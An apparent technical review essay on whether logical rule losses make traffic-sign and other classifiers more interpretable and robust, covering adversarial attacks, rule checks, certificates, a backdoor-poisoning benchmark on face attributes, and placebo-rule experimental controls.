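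The essay's results for image models are more relevant to traffic signs. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. With a different architecture but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a rule-trained network also has a newer architecture than its baseline, the architecture alone could make it easier to interpret.

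Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes each neuron in a language model fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron can still contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts. For example, one neuron adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels.

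Neurons that are easy to interpret aren't necessarily the best at detecting concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The number of neurons involved also matters, because a person can't follow thousands of them at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9%.

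inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token (a word or part of one) as the smallest.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from the image classifier AlexNet, where principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than individual neurons did. So PCA can describe a representation well, even though a plot of two components is weak evidence.

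These findings affect how to set up the comparison, though they don't establish how readable an ordinary traffic-sign network would be. The λ = 0 network should have the same architecture and attribute heads as the network trained with rules, and the heads should be trained on the same labels. The researcher should also search equally hard for readable directions and neurons in both networks. Otherwise, the network trained with rules may seem more interpretable only because its designers named some of its units.

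### Biological rules in a sparse autoencoder

ProtSAE, the sparse autoencoder that Liu and colleagues trained on a protein language model, is one of the clearer cases in which logical rules acted directly on a latent space. The rules came from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of protein functions and the relationships between them. Liu and colleagues tested how well the autoencoder's units predicted the functions of proteins, averaging over three branches of the catalogue:

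| Method | Best F-score | Precision-recall area | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on the protein model | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

Higher is better in every column. The precision-recall area summarises how precision and recall trade off as the threshold changes. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a protein with the function above one without it, so random ranking would score 0.5.

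ProtSAE beat the ordinary autoencoder by a wide margin, but the rules weren't the only difference between them. ProtSAE also used concept labels while learning its units, whereas the ordinary autoencoder used them only afterwards, to train probes. A linear probe on the original protein model did nearly as well as ProtSAE overall and did better on precision-recall area, so much of the biological information was already easy to read without the rules.

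Liu and colleagues ran the most important control, removing the rule loss and retraining with the labels still in place. They report a clear fall in both AUC and reconstruction accuracy. This is better evidence for the rule loss than the table is. However, none of their four ablations replaced the real rules with scrambled ones, so the benefit could come from extra geometric constraints of any kind.

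Another ablation suggests that the labels are important. ProtSAE normally prevents the reconstruction error from changing the weights that detect concepts. When Liu and colleagues removed this protection, reconstruction improved slightly but AUC fell sharply.

They also tested interventions on seven concepts. They hid half of each protein sequence and had the model fill it in, with and without strengthening the unit for that concept. Strengthening it made the predicted structures more similar to those of natural proteins with the intended property. A comparison with equally strong edits to unrelated units would show whether the effect was specific to the concept.

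### Anchoring a colour

A loss can also shape the latent space without any logical rule. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders to compress and reproduce colours. Each colour became a point on a sphere in a space of four or five dimensions. For a few examples labelled "red", an extra loss pulled the point z towards a fixed direction v:

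**anchor loss = 1 − z · v**

The loss is zero when the point lies exactly in the chosen direction. Another term pushes all the points apart.

On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had a "red" label, or about 0.09%. This percentage understates the supervision, because the examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. Pure red received its label 8% of the time, so it would have appeared with that label about 15 times.

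Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of each point that lies along v while the network is running. Weight ablation permanently sets the weights connected to that dimension to zero. The table shows how much each method increased the error in reproducing a colour:

| Colour | Suppression | Weight ablation | Weight ablation after training with repulsion |
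| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppression removed red without affecting the other colours. Weight ablation removed red but also destroyed cyan, because cyan lay on the opposite side of the same dimension. To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained another version with terms that pushed all colours away from the dimension reserved for red, while the anchor pulled red towards it. In that version, weight ablation removed only red.

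Each experiment used 60 networks trained with different seeds, which is much better than relying on one run. However, the table shows the most selective network from a shortlist of the best runs. Selectivity here is how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the increase in error (R², where 1 is perfect). For suppression, the chosen network scored 0.99 and the average was 0.95. For weight ablation with repulsion, the chosen network scored 0.98, but the average was 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so this permanent removal was less reliable than it appears from the table.

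Fraser and Wielopolski also removed a second anchor, which had organised vivid colours into a wheel, and found that suppression still worked. But they didn't compare their networks with an autoencoder trained without any anchor. A researcher could use a probe to find the direction for red in such a network after training, and then suppress it. Because only three numbers describe each colour, this might work almost as well.

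## Measuring whether the model is more robust

A sign classifier can fail because someone altered the photograph, because the road looks unlike the training data, or because the training data contained errors. Each problem needs its own test:

| Kind of robustness | What the experimenter changes | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small adversarial changes | Each test photograph, within a fixed limit, in the most harmful way an attack can find | Share of photographs the network still classifies correctly |
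| Distribution shift | The conditions in the test photographs, such as the weather or the background | Accuracy under the old and the new conditions |
| Noisy labels | A known share of the training labels | Accuracy on test photographs with correct labels |
| Poisoned training data | Some training photographs and their labels, to plant a visual mark | How often the mark produces the attacker's answer, and accuracy without the mark |

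A gain on one of these tests says nothing about the others. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, compared several sign classifiers trained without rules. Some used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. These are their accuracies under three kinds of change:

| Training | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | Stickers on stop signs | Altered contrast |
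| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.1% | 5% | 57.6% |
| On images with small pixel changes | 71.8% | 37.5% | 32.0% |
| On images with small adversarial patches | 28.8% | 90% | 62.2% |

Training on pixel changes made the network much worse at handling altered contrast. Training on patches nearly solved the sticker problem but left the network less robust to pixel changes than ordinary training did.

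### The redundancy argument

The usual explanation for why rules should help is redundancy: an attacker may have to change several of the network's answers at once.

Suppose an attack fools each of three attribute detectors with probability 0.3. If the detectors fail independently, the attack fools all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If they share one backbone (the layers that compute the common representation) and always fail together, the probability is 0.3, and the second and third detectors add no protection. Real networks probably fall somewhere in between. If the detectors' failures are perfectly correlated in half of all attacks and independent in the other half, the probability is about 0.16.

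Gürel and colleagues proved that rules can improve robustness, but their proof assumes independent errors. In the simplest case, a system has n detectors for sufficient conditions and n for necessary ones, and the main classifier is always wrong under attack. The system's accuracy then satisfies:

**accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(t − f)²)**

Here t is the probability that a detector supports the right answer when it should, and f is the probability that it supports the wrong one. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the guarantee is 88% for three detectors of each kind and 99.9% for ten. This requires that t and f keep these values under attack and that the detectors are independent. An attacker who can change every detector at once breaks both assumptions.

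An experimenter can check whether the detectors fail independently by counting how often they are all wrong together. Suppose each of the three detectors is wrong on 300 of 1,000 attacked photographs. Independent detectors would all be wrong on about 27 of the same photographs. If all three are wrong together on 240, they provide very little redundancy.

A rule loss could even raise this count, because it penalises contradictions between the network's heads, and training can remove a contradiction by making the heads' mistakes match. This risk is greater in designs like NeuroShield's, where all the heads share a backbone.

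The protection also depends on which mistake the attacker wants to cause. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system with one detector for cats and another for animals. An attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as a cat has to fool both detectors. If the picture shows a dog, the animal detector is already positive, so the attacker only has to fool the cat detector. Similarly, a rule about shape can't distinguish a 30 km/h sign from a 50 km/h sign, because both are round.

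### Rejecting contradictory answers

A rule loss applies only during training, so an attack can make the finished network return contradictory answers, such as "stop sign" and "round". A rule check at prediction time can reject these answers.

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested both uses of the rules. Their check computes the rule penalty for each new image and rejects the image if the penalty exceeds a threshold. For "stop sign implies octagonal", the penalty is one minus the Reichenbach truth value:

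**penalty = A × (1 − B)**

Suppose an attack on a photograph of a no-entry sign raises the score for "stop sign" (A) to 0.95 but leaves the score for "octagonal" (B) at 0.1. The penalty is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject the photograph. If the attack also raises "octagonal" to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.095 and the photograph passes.

The same rule can't detect an attack that hides a real stop sign. If the network outputs "speed limit" and "octagonal", A is close to zero and the rule holds. Detecting this mistake requires another rule, such as "speed limit implies round". An attack could also satisfy many implications at once by suppressing every label. To discourage this, Melacci and colleagues gave ten times the usual weight to a rule that pushes the network to predict one of the main classes.

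The check only works if an attack makes the network break its rules. The rule loss can work against this, because a network that obeyed the rules on every input would never trigger the check, however wrong its answers. Melacci and colleagues call this pairing, and they found it in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The rules there only linked each class to one of 20 broader groups, and attacked images often received a wrong class together with the group that matched that class. On a third dataset, which labels objects and their parts, the check worked better for networks trained without the rule loss.

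A low rate of rule violations under attack is therefore not evidence of robustness.

### Attacks that take the rules into account

A fair test attacks everything the defence relies on. If a network with parallel heads used the rules only in training, fooling the sign-type head is enough to change the label. Once a check compares the label with the attributes, the attack has to include the rule penalty. Melacci and colleagues built an attack that keeps the change to the image below a fixed size and minimises:

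**score of the correct class − score of a wrong class + a × rule penalty**

Setting a to zero represents an attacker who doesn't know about the rules. To represent an informed attacker, the experimenter should try several values of a and report the most damaging one. If the claim also covers the concepts, the experimenter should attack the attribute heads separately.

Attacks that respect rules can be very effective. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) studied attacks that keep an image's labels consistent with each other. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) studied attacks in which the altered input must obey the constraints of its domain. These attacks caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, and about half succeeded even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features.

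It is also important to use several attacks. AutoAttack, a standard suite, contains four:

- **APGD-CE** follows the gradient to increase the network's loss and adjusts its own step size.
- **APGD-T** does the same but aims at particular wrong classes, one at a time.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class.
- **Square** uses only the network's output scores, so it works without gradients.

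Melacci and colleagues ran all four, plus their own rule-aware attack, on a set of animal photographs. The set had seven main classes, such as zebra and penguin, and further labels for properties such as "mammal". One rule was that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird. Only 30% of the training images had any labels, and those were missing 90% of the possible labels, so the rules supplied a lot of information that the labels didn't.

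The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 with its last convolutional layer retrained. The lowest result in each row is in bold. "Rule-free check" is an existing method that rejects images whose representations are far from the training data.

| Network | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | Rule-aware attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 98.6% | 21.9% | **12.9%** | 20.0% | 96.3% | 25.6% |
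| Rule loss only | 99.1% | 51.1% | **18.0%** | 29.5% | 97.7% | 31.7% |
| Rule check only | 92.7% | **36.8%** | 90.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 39.3% |
| Rule loss and rule check | 93.2% | 66.6% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | **60.7%** |
| Rule-free check | 98.6% | 38.3% | 87.3% | 97.0% | 99.6% | **37.3%** |

The rule loss raised accuracy by 5 points under the most damaging attack on each network. Running only APGD-CE would have overstated the gain as 29 points.

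Even the lowest result may overstate the model's robustness. The usual AutoAttack score counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, but the table reports each attack separately. The rule-aware attack also used a simpler search than APGD, without its restarts or adaptive steps. The main missing test is APGD with the rule penalty added, which might reduce the 60.7% further.

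### Signs that an attack has failed

Some defences make the gradient useless without making the network any safer. This is called gradient masking, and the flat slopes of the fuzzy losses described earlier can cause it. There are several warning signs:

- Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a proper worst case can't be better than no attack.
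- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than one with full access.
- Accuracy stays well above zero even when the attack may change the image as much as it likes.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts, which means that the original attack stopped too early.

The first sign appears in the table, where the network with only a rule check scores 92.7% without an attack and 99.7% under FAB-T. The score is higher under attack because Melacci and colleagues counted rejecting an attacked image as correct and rejecting a clean image as a mistake, so a system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and 0% on clean images.

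Experimenters should report how many clean images the system rejects and how many attacked images get past the check with a wrong label. They should also compare networks at the same rejection rate on clean images.

### What the rule loss contributed

The experiments by Melacci and colleagues are dated, and newer attacks might lower all of their figures. They are still useful because they separate the effect of the rule loss from the effect of the rule check.

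The rule loss alone raised the lowest accuracy from 12.9% to 18.0%. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 26.0% to 28.3%. The rule check alone reached 36.8% on the animals, about the same as the rule-free check at 37.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 6 points, while the rule-free check didn't lower it. Combining the rule loss and the rule check reached 60.7%, so the rule loss helped most when the rules were also checked at prediction time. The paper didn't report the rule-free check on a network trained with the rule loss, which would show whether the larger gain depends on using the rules both in training and at prediction time.

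Melacci and colleagues also trained networks in which only the final layer could change, so the rule loss couldn't affect the representation. In those networks, the rule loss raised the lowest accuracy only from 14.9% to 15.4%. The gain was ten times as large when the last convolutional layer could change too. This suggests that part of the rule loss's small benefit came from changing the representation, although the second group of networks also had more adjustable weights.

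Because a rule loss can't guarantee that the rules hold on new inputs, some researchers search for inputs that break the rules and train on those. In *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, Minervini and Riedel (2018) did this for networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They searched for plausible sentences on which the network broke the rules as badly as possible, and training on these made the networks more robust to such examples. But this is also a form of adversarial training, so a fair control would train just as much on adversarial examples chosen without the rules.

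### Separate detectors for each attribute

Gürel and colleagues used separate models instead of a rule loss. They added detectors for borders and contents, such as an octagonal border or the digits "50", to an ordinary sign classifier. A probabilistic model then combines all the outputs with 24 rules to choose the final label. The rules give one necessary condition and one sufficient condition for each of 12 sign types.

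| Test | Main classifier alone | With detectors and rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Pixel changes of up to 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |
| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Altered contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |

The sticker test used 40 stop signs, so the improvement is from 2 correct answers to 35. This supports the redundancy argument less strongly than it seems to, because the attacks behind the sticker and pixel results targeted only the main classifier. The detectors therefore faced images designed to fool a different model. Some parts of the full system aren't differentiable, so a standard gradient attack can't pass through it. To attack the whole system, Gürel and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate its answers and attacked the substitute. This is a better test, but the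 attacks would be weak if the substitute imitated the system poorly.

Two choices also make the table look somewhat better. The system has a setting for the expected frequency of attacks, and its designers used a different value for each type of test, though they report that the gains persist with one fixed value. They also tried 15 kinds of image corruption but present only the three that lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points, so an average over all 15 would probably show a smaller benefit.

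These 2021 results support using separately trained detectors at prediction time. They don't show that training a single network with a rule loss would give the same protection.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, so it doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks are. Yang and colleagues built certificates for systems that combine neural detectors with a logical model. They first use existing methods to calculate the most that a small change to the image can move each detector's probability, then calculate the most that this can shift the final probability. If a system gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.8 and the proven limit on the shift is 0.25, the probability can't fall below 0.55, so the answer stays the same.

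On primate images, with rules about how species fit into broader groups, the reported certified robustness was above 50% even with half of the detectors under attack. On a stock market news task, it was almost 100% with every detector under attack. However, the news test limited how far each detector's confidence could move, not how much an attacker could edit the text.

The primate result depends on the assumption that the attacker reaches only half of the detectors, chosen at random. If the detectors share a backbone, any change to the image reaches all of them. The certificates also become hard to compute for complex sets of rules.

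A network can receive a robustness certificate without being trained on rules. *MultiGuard* (2022) certifies classifiers that can assign several labels to one input. It uses smoothing, which combines a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. A smoothed network trained without the rule loss is therefore a natural baseline. The verified results by Flinkow and colleagues do involve a rule loss, but their rules, such as "the correct digit keeps the highest score", were statements about robustness, unlike "stop sign implies octagonal".

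### Noisy labels

Rules can reveal some labelling errors. *DOST* (2023) uses rules such as "if this label applies, those labels don't" to separate the training examples whose labels contradict each other from the rest. This approach can't find errors that break no rule. For example, rules would expose a stop sign labelled "30 km/h" if its shape is still labelled "octagonal", but not a 30 km/h sign labelled "50 km/h", because both speed limit signs are round.

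A test should include both kinds of error. The experimenter could replace 20% of the sign-type labels with random ones in one set of runs, and with other types of the same shape in a second set. The rules can help to find errors only in the first set, so a similar gain in both would suggest that something else caused it.

The source of the attribute labels also affects the robustness test. If the experimenter looks up each sign's shape before corrupting its type label, the network receives correct shape labels that partly compensate for the wrong type labels. The λ = 0 network needs the same shape labels for a fair comparison.

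### Poisoned training data

Earlier evidence on backdoor attacks came from models that apply their rules at prediction time. The bachelor's thesis *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Becerra Merodio, 2025, Delft University of Technology) tested the semantic loss, which acts only during training. The network predicted 40 attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs. The attack placed a small square on 10% of the training images and added the label "mustache". The rules included that "mustache" implies "male" and excludes "no beard".

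Attack success is the share of marked test images that the network labels "mustache". Balanced accuracy covers all the attributes on clean images.

| Rules in training | Rule weight λ | Attack success | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 98.8% | about 77% |
| All 50 rules | 0.2 | 68.1% | about 77% |
| 48 rules that don't mention mustaches | 0.2 | 99.5% | about 77% |
| 4 rules that mention mustaches | 0.2 | 99.9% | about 77% |
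| All 50 rules | 2 | 9.4% | 63.2% |
| 4 rules that mention mustaches | 2 | 41.9% | 73.1% |

At the lower weight, the 48 rules that didn't mention the attacker's label gave no protection, while the full set gave some. This suggests the content of the rules matters, not just their number. The four mustache rules had no effect at the same weight, possibly because the software sums the penalties, so fewer rules produce a smaller loss.

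The size of the effect is uncertain because each result comes from one seed. With all 50 rules and λ = 0.2, attack success ranged from 68.1% to 78.2% across nine runs that varied the size and position of the square. The 68.1% in the table is the lowest of the nine. Attack success was also still fluctuating when training ended.

The 9.4% result could also come from vacuous satisfaction, because the attack fails completely if the network never predicts "mustache". Only about 4% of the faces have mustaches, so a measure that covers all 40 attributes would barely change if the network missed them all. To rule this out, an experimenter should report how many real mustaches the network still finds.

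The attack was also easy to correct with the rules, because it added "mustache" but left labels such as "no beard" in place, so many poisoned examples contradicted the rules. An attacker who knew the rules would change those labels too. The poisoned examples would then be consistent with the rules, and the rule loss would have much less to correct.

### Distribution shift

A good test of robustness to distribution shift recombines elements of the training data. Suppose the training photographs show stop signs mostly in cities and speed limit signs mostly in the countryside. The test photographs should reverse this pattern. A network that relied on the background will do worse on them, while one that learned the shapes of the signs should not.

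Another test keeps the concepts fixed and changes the rule that uses them. The network that swaps 0 and 1 in the earlier XOR example would fail this test if its concepts were used for addition. Marconato and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an ambulance reuses the concepts of a car that treats pedestrians as red lights. If a new rule lets the ambulance run red lights in an emergency, it may also fail to stop for pedestrians.

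The comparison should include the drop in accuracy under the shift as well as the final accuracy. If the network with rules falls from 96% to 84% and the λ = 0 network falls from 92% to 80%, the network with rules is more accurate in both conditions, but both lose 12 points. The rules have made the network better at the task without making it less sensitive to the shift.

The shift used in the test also has to stay out of training. If the training photographs include artificial fog, a fog test measures accuracy in familiar conditions. Choosing λ, the rejection threshold or the stopping point by accuracy in fog has a similar effect. The experimenter should make these choices using ordinary validation photographs or a different kind of shift, and run the final test only once.

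## Testing whether the content of the rules matters

A network trained with rules may do better than a λ = 0 network for reasons other than the content of the rules. Any extra loss term sends more gradient into the shared layers, changes the network's confidence, and can reduce overfitting. These effects might occur even if the rules were nonsense.

To test whether the content of the rules matters, a researcher can scramble that content while keeping the architecture, the number of loss terms and their strength the same. The scrambled rules serve as a placebo.

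### The arms of the experiment

An arm is one training condition, run with several seeds. A full test compares the true rules with these arms:

| Arm | What the researcher changes | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | Sets λ to zero but keeps the attribute heads and their labels | Whether the rule loss has any effect |
| Placebo rules | Reassigns the attributes among the sign types | Whether the content of the rules matters |
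| False rules | Uses rules that contradict the labels | Whether the loss is strong enough to influence the network |
| Non-logical regulariser | Replaces the rule loss with a general technique, such as label smoothing | Whether a simpler method works as well |
| One rule left out | Removes one rule and keeps the total strength the same | Which rules contribute |
| λ sweep | Repeats the true and placebo arms at several rule weights | Whether the result depends on one choice of λ |

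Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct sign type from 1 to, say, 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 among the other types. This makes the network less confident, so it is a poor match for the semantic loss, which pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. The entropy penalty that Xu and colleagues used on handwritten digits is a closer match.

Leaving out a rule can be misleading if another rule implies it. A network trained without "stop sign implies octagonal" is still under the same constraint if the rules include "not octagonal implies not stop sign". Removing a rule also weakens the total penalty if the software sums the terms, so replacing it with a placebo version is better. If the content matters, replacing a stop sign rule should affect stop signs more than speed limit signs.

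In the λ sweep, the gap between the curves for the true and placebo rules measures how much the content of the rules matters. If both curves peak at λ = 0.5 and then fall together, the rule loss is acting mainly as a general regulariser.

### Matching the placebo to the true rules

A simple way to make placebo rules is to shuffle the shape column in the table of sign types and their shapes. Every rule keeps its form, every sign type still has exactly one shape, and each shape still applies to the same number of types.

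But randomly shuffling the shapes among the sign types leaves many rules true. The German benchmark has 25 round types, 15 triangular ones, and one each for the octagon, the diamond and the inverted triangle. The expected number of types that keep the correct shape is (25² + 15² + 3) / 43, or about 20. Even a careful reassignment can't make every rule false. The 25 round types would all need another shape, and only 18 other shapes are available in the table, so at least seven rules stay true. A researcher should choose a reassignment close to that minimum and report how many rules remain true.

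*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) deals with a similar problem in experiments that train a model on a teacher's choices between words. One control shuffles the choices at random. A stricter control keeps the overall set of chosen words the same but makes half of the choices differ from the teacher's.

The placebo rules must be **satisfiable**, meaning that the network can obey them all and still do its task. Suppose careless scrambling produced both "stop sign implies round" and "stop sign implies triangular", alongside a rule that every sign has one shape. The network could obey all three only by never predicting "stop sign", so it would get every stop sign wrong. Shuffling within the shape column avoids this.

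Labels can cause the same problem. If the shape head learns from correct shape labels, the placebo rule "stop sign implies triangular" contradicts them and becomes a false rule. One solution is to give every arm a second set of attribute heads that are trained without labels, and apply the rule loss only to those. The placebo then trains the network to group sign types arbitrarily, which it can do while still naming every sign correctly. However, the experiment then tests a slightly different system from the original.

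Without shape labels, a researcher who swaps the words "round" and "triangular" in every rule might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the rules' content doesn't matter. The swap only exchanges two outputs in the training problem, so the network would do just as well. The scrambling has to change which sign types are grouped together.

**Gradient size.** Using the same λ in both arms doesn't guarantee equal strength. In the earlier semantic-loss example, where the network gave "stop sign" 0.9, the true rule had a slope of +0.625 on that answer. If the network gives "triangular" 0.1 for the same photograph, the placebo "stop sign implies triangular" has a slope of 0.9 / 0.19 = +4.74, more than seven times as large. The researcher can correct for this by measuring the average size of the gradient that each set of rules sends into the shared representation:

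**placebo λ = true λ × (average gradient from true rules / average gradient from placebo rules)**

If the average gradient is 0.02 for the true rules and 0.05 for the placebo rules, and the true rules have λ = 1, the placebo rules need λ = 0.4 to match. But the gradient from the true rules may be small because they fit the images and the network learns them quickly, so equalising the gradients could remove part of the effect under study. It seems safest to run the placebo both with the same λ and with the matched gradient.

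True and placebo rules also differ in whether the network can extend them to new cases. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) pairs each arithmetic rule in its training text with a control that has the same range of answers but no pattern. For the rule "the sum plus 18", the control adds a random number from 1 to 18 to each sum. Results on unseen sums in the control arm show how often the network succeeds through chance and memory. For traffic signs, a researcher could leave a few triangular types out of the rules and check whether the "triangular" unit still responds to them. A placebo rule that groups signs arbitrarily gives the network no visual pattern to extend to the omitted types.

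### Dividing up the gain

Suppose the arms reach these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Arm | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No rules | 80% |
| Placebo rules | 83% |
| True rules | 84% |
| False rules | 76% |

The gain from the true rules then splits into two parts:

**total gain = (placebo − no rules) + (true rules − placebo) = 3 + 1 = 4 points**

Rules with scrambled content also produce three of the four points, so only one point depends on the content. If a paper compared the true rules only with no rules, all four points would appear to come from knowledge about signs.

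A paper that compared only the true rules with the false ones would be even more misleading, because it would report a difference of 8 points, half of which is harm from the false rules. False rules are still worth including to check that the loss affects the network. If they changed nothing, a tie between true and placebo rules would mean only that the network had ignored both.

The split depends on the placebo being harmless. If contradictions with the labels lowered the placebo network's score by one point, a placebo without them would have reached 84%, and the content of the true rules would have contributed nothing.

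The generic and content-specific parts of the gain also need to be measured separately for each outcome, because content can matter for one measure and not another. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) trained a small model to imitate the decisions of language-model agents, using vectors that represented each agent's reasoning. In the control arm, the model received another agent's reasoning from the same date and round. When the model predicted one step at a time, this lowered its score by 4.5 points. When it had to continue from its own predictions, the control scored 0.45 points higher than the version with the real reasoning and 2.7 points higher than a model retrained without any reasoning vectors, so the whole gain on that measure was generic.

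*HypoKG* (2026) found a similar contrast when language models wrote biomedical hypotheses from chains of linked facts. Scrambling the middle of each chain while keeping its endpoints lowered the score for how well claims matched their evidence from about 2.8 to 2.0 in one condition. Novelty scores didn't change significantly.

### Random knowledge in language models

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about missing placebo controls. It studies systems that supply a language model with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. When a sentence mentions AT&T, for instance, the system finds the entry for AT&T and adds that information to the text or the model's internal vectors.

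Fu and colleagues tested five such systems on 12 datasets. They kept the fine-tuning procedure the same and replaced the matching entry with a randomly chosen one, in both training and testing. For some systems they also tried plain Gaussian noise. Each arm had five runs. These are some of the results, as F1 scores:

| System and task | No added knowledge | Matching knowledge | Random knowledge | Noise |
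| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a text | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| ERNIE, types of entity | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| KeBioLM, names of diseases | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | Not reported |
| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | Not reported |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 84.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 | Not reported |

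On 11 of the 12 datasets, the scores with matching and random knowledge differed by less than one point, and random knowledge sometimes scored higher. The exception was FewRel, where matching knowledge scored 2.3 points higher. Fu and colleagues suspect that the knowledge revealed the answers there, because the task was to name the relation between two entities and the graph's vectors encode those relations.

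The table provides weaker evidence that random knowledge beats no knowledge. The figures in the first column come from earlier papers, and LUKE builds on RoBERTa while its baseline is BERT-large. Some of the apparent gain from random knowledge may therefore come from a better starting model.

In another test, Fu and colleagues examined how a trained ERNIE model used the knowledge by replacing the matching entries in its input with random ones. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of its predictions stayed the same, and the vector it uses for classification barely changed.

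Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the graphs are too large and complicated for a model to interpret during fine-tuning, so the added knowledge acts as noise. Noise can still help by reducing overfitting, as data augmentation does. Consistent with this, all three kinds of injection narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Adding more facts per entity also tended to shrink the advantage of matching knowledge over random knowledge. Fu and colleagues say other explanations are possible.

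The remedy was to inject less and simpler knowledge. They replaced detailed facts from Wikidata, which has more than 80 million entities, with broad categories from WordNet, which has about 117,000 concepts. The entry for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, became "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal".

With these categories, matching knowledge scored 87.3 on FewRel and random knowledge scored 83.4, a difference of 3.9 points. But the model without added knowledge had scored 84.9, so about 1.5 points of the difference came from random knowledge lowering the score, which is the problem with false rules. FewRel was also the only dataset where matching knowledge had already done better.

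The other tests of the remedy are less convincing. On TACRED, matching knowledge scored 5.5 points higher than random knowledge, but the scores with random knowledge had a standard deviation of 8.8. On entity types, the difference was only 0.4 points. In a test with ChatGPT, the categories raised correct answers from 44 to 46 out of 50, but the test did not include random categories for comparison.

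The result shows that researchers across a whole line of work can report gains from knowledge for years without checking whether the knowledge is responsible. It doesn't show that rule losses are generic regularisers, because these systems give knowledge to a language model as an input, while a rule loss acts only through the gradient during training.

### Later evidence that content can matter

In July 2026, Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, reported the opposite result for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A small knowledge graph contained facts such as "a key opens a door". In one version, the agent earned bonuses for progress consistent with the graph. In another, a mask blocked actions that the graph didn't support. The table shows a measure of learning speed over 30 seeds:

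| Use of the graph | No graph | Shuffled graph | Correct graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonuses | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Action mask | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Of the 0.26 gain from the bonuses, 0.20 depended on the content of the rules and 0.06 was generic. The shuffle kept the number of facts and how often each item appeared on either side of a relation. Using a simpler learner, Syed confirmed that a second kind of shuffle, which swaps the ends of existing links, also removed the benefit.

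However, shuffling also weakened the signal. The agent received a bonus only if the graph contained the relevant correct fact, so shuffling tended to remove bonuses without adding misplaced ones. A stricter control would give equally large bonuses for irrelevant events.

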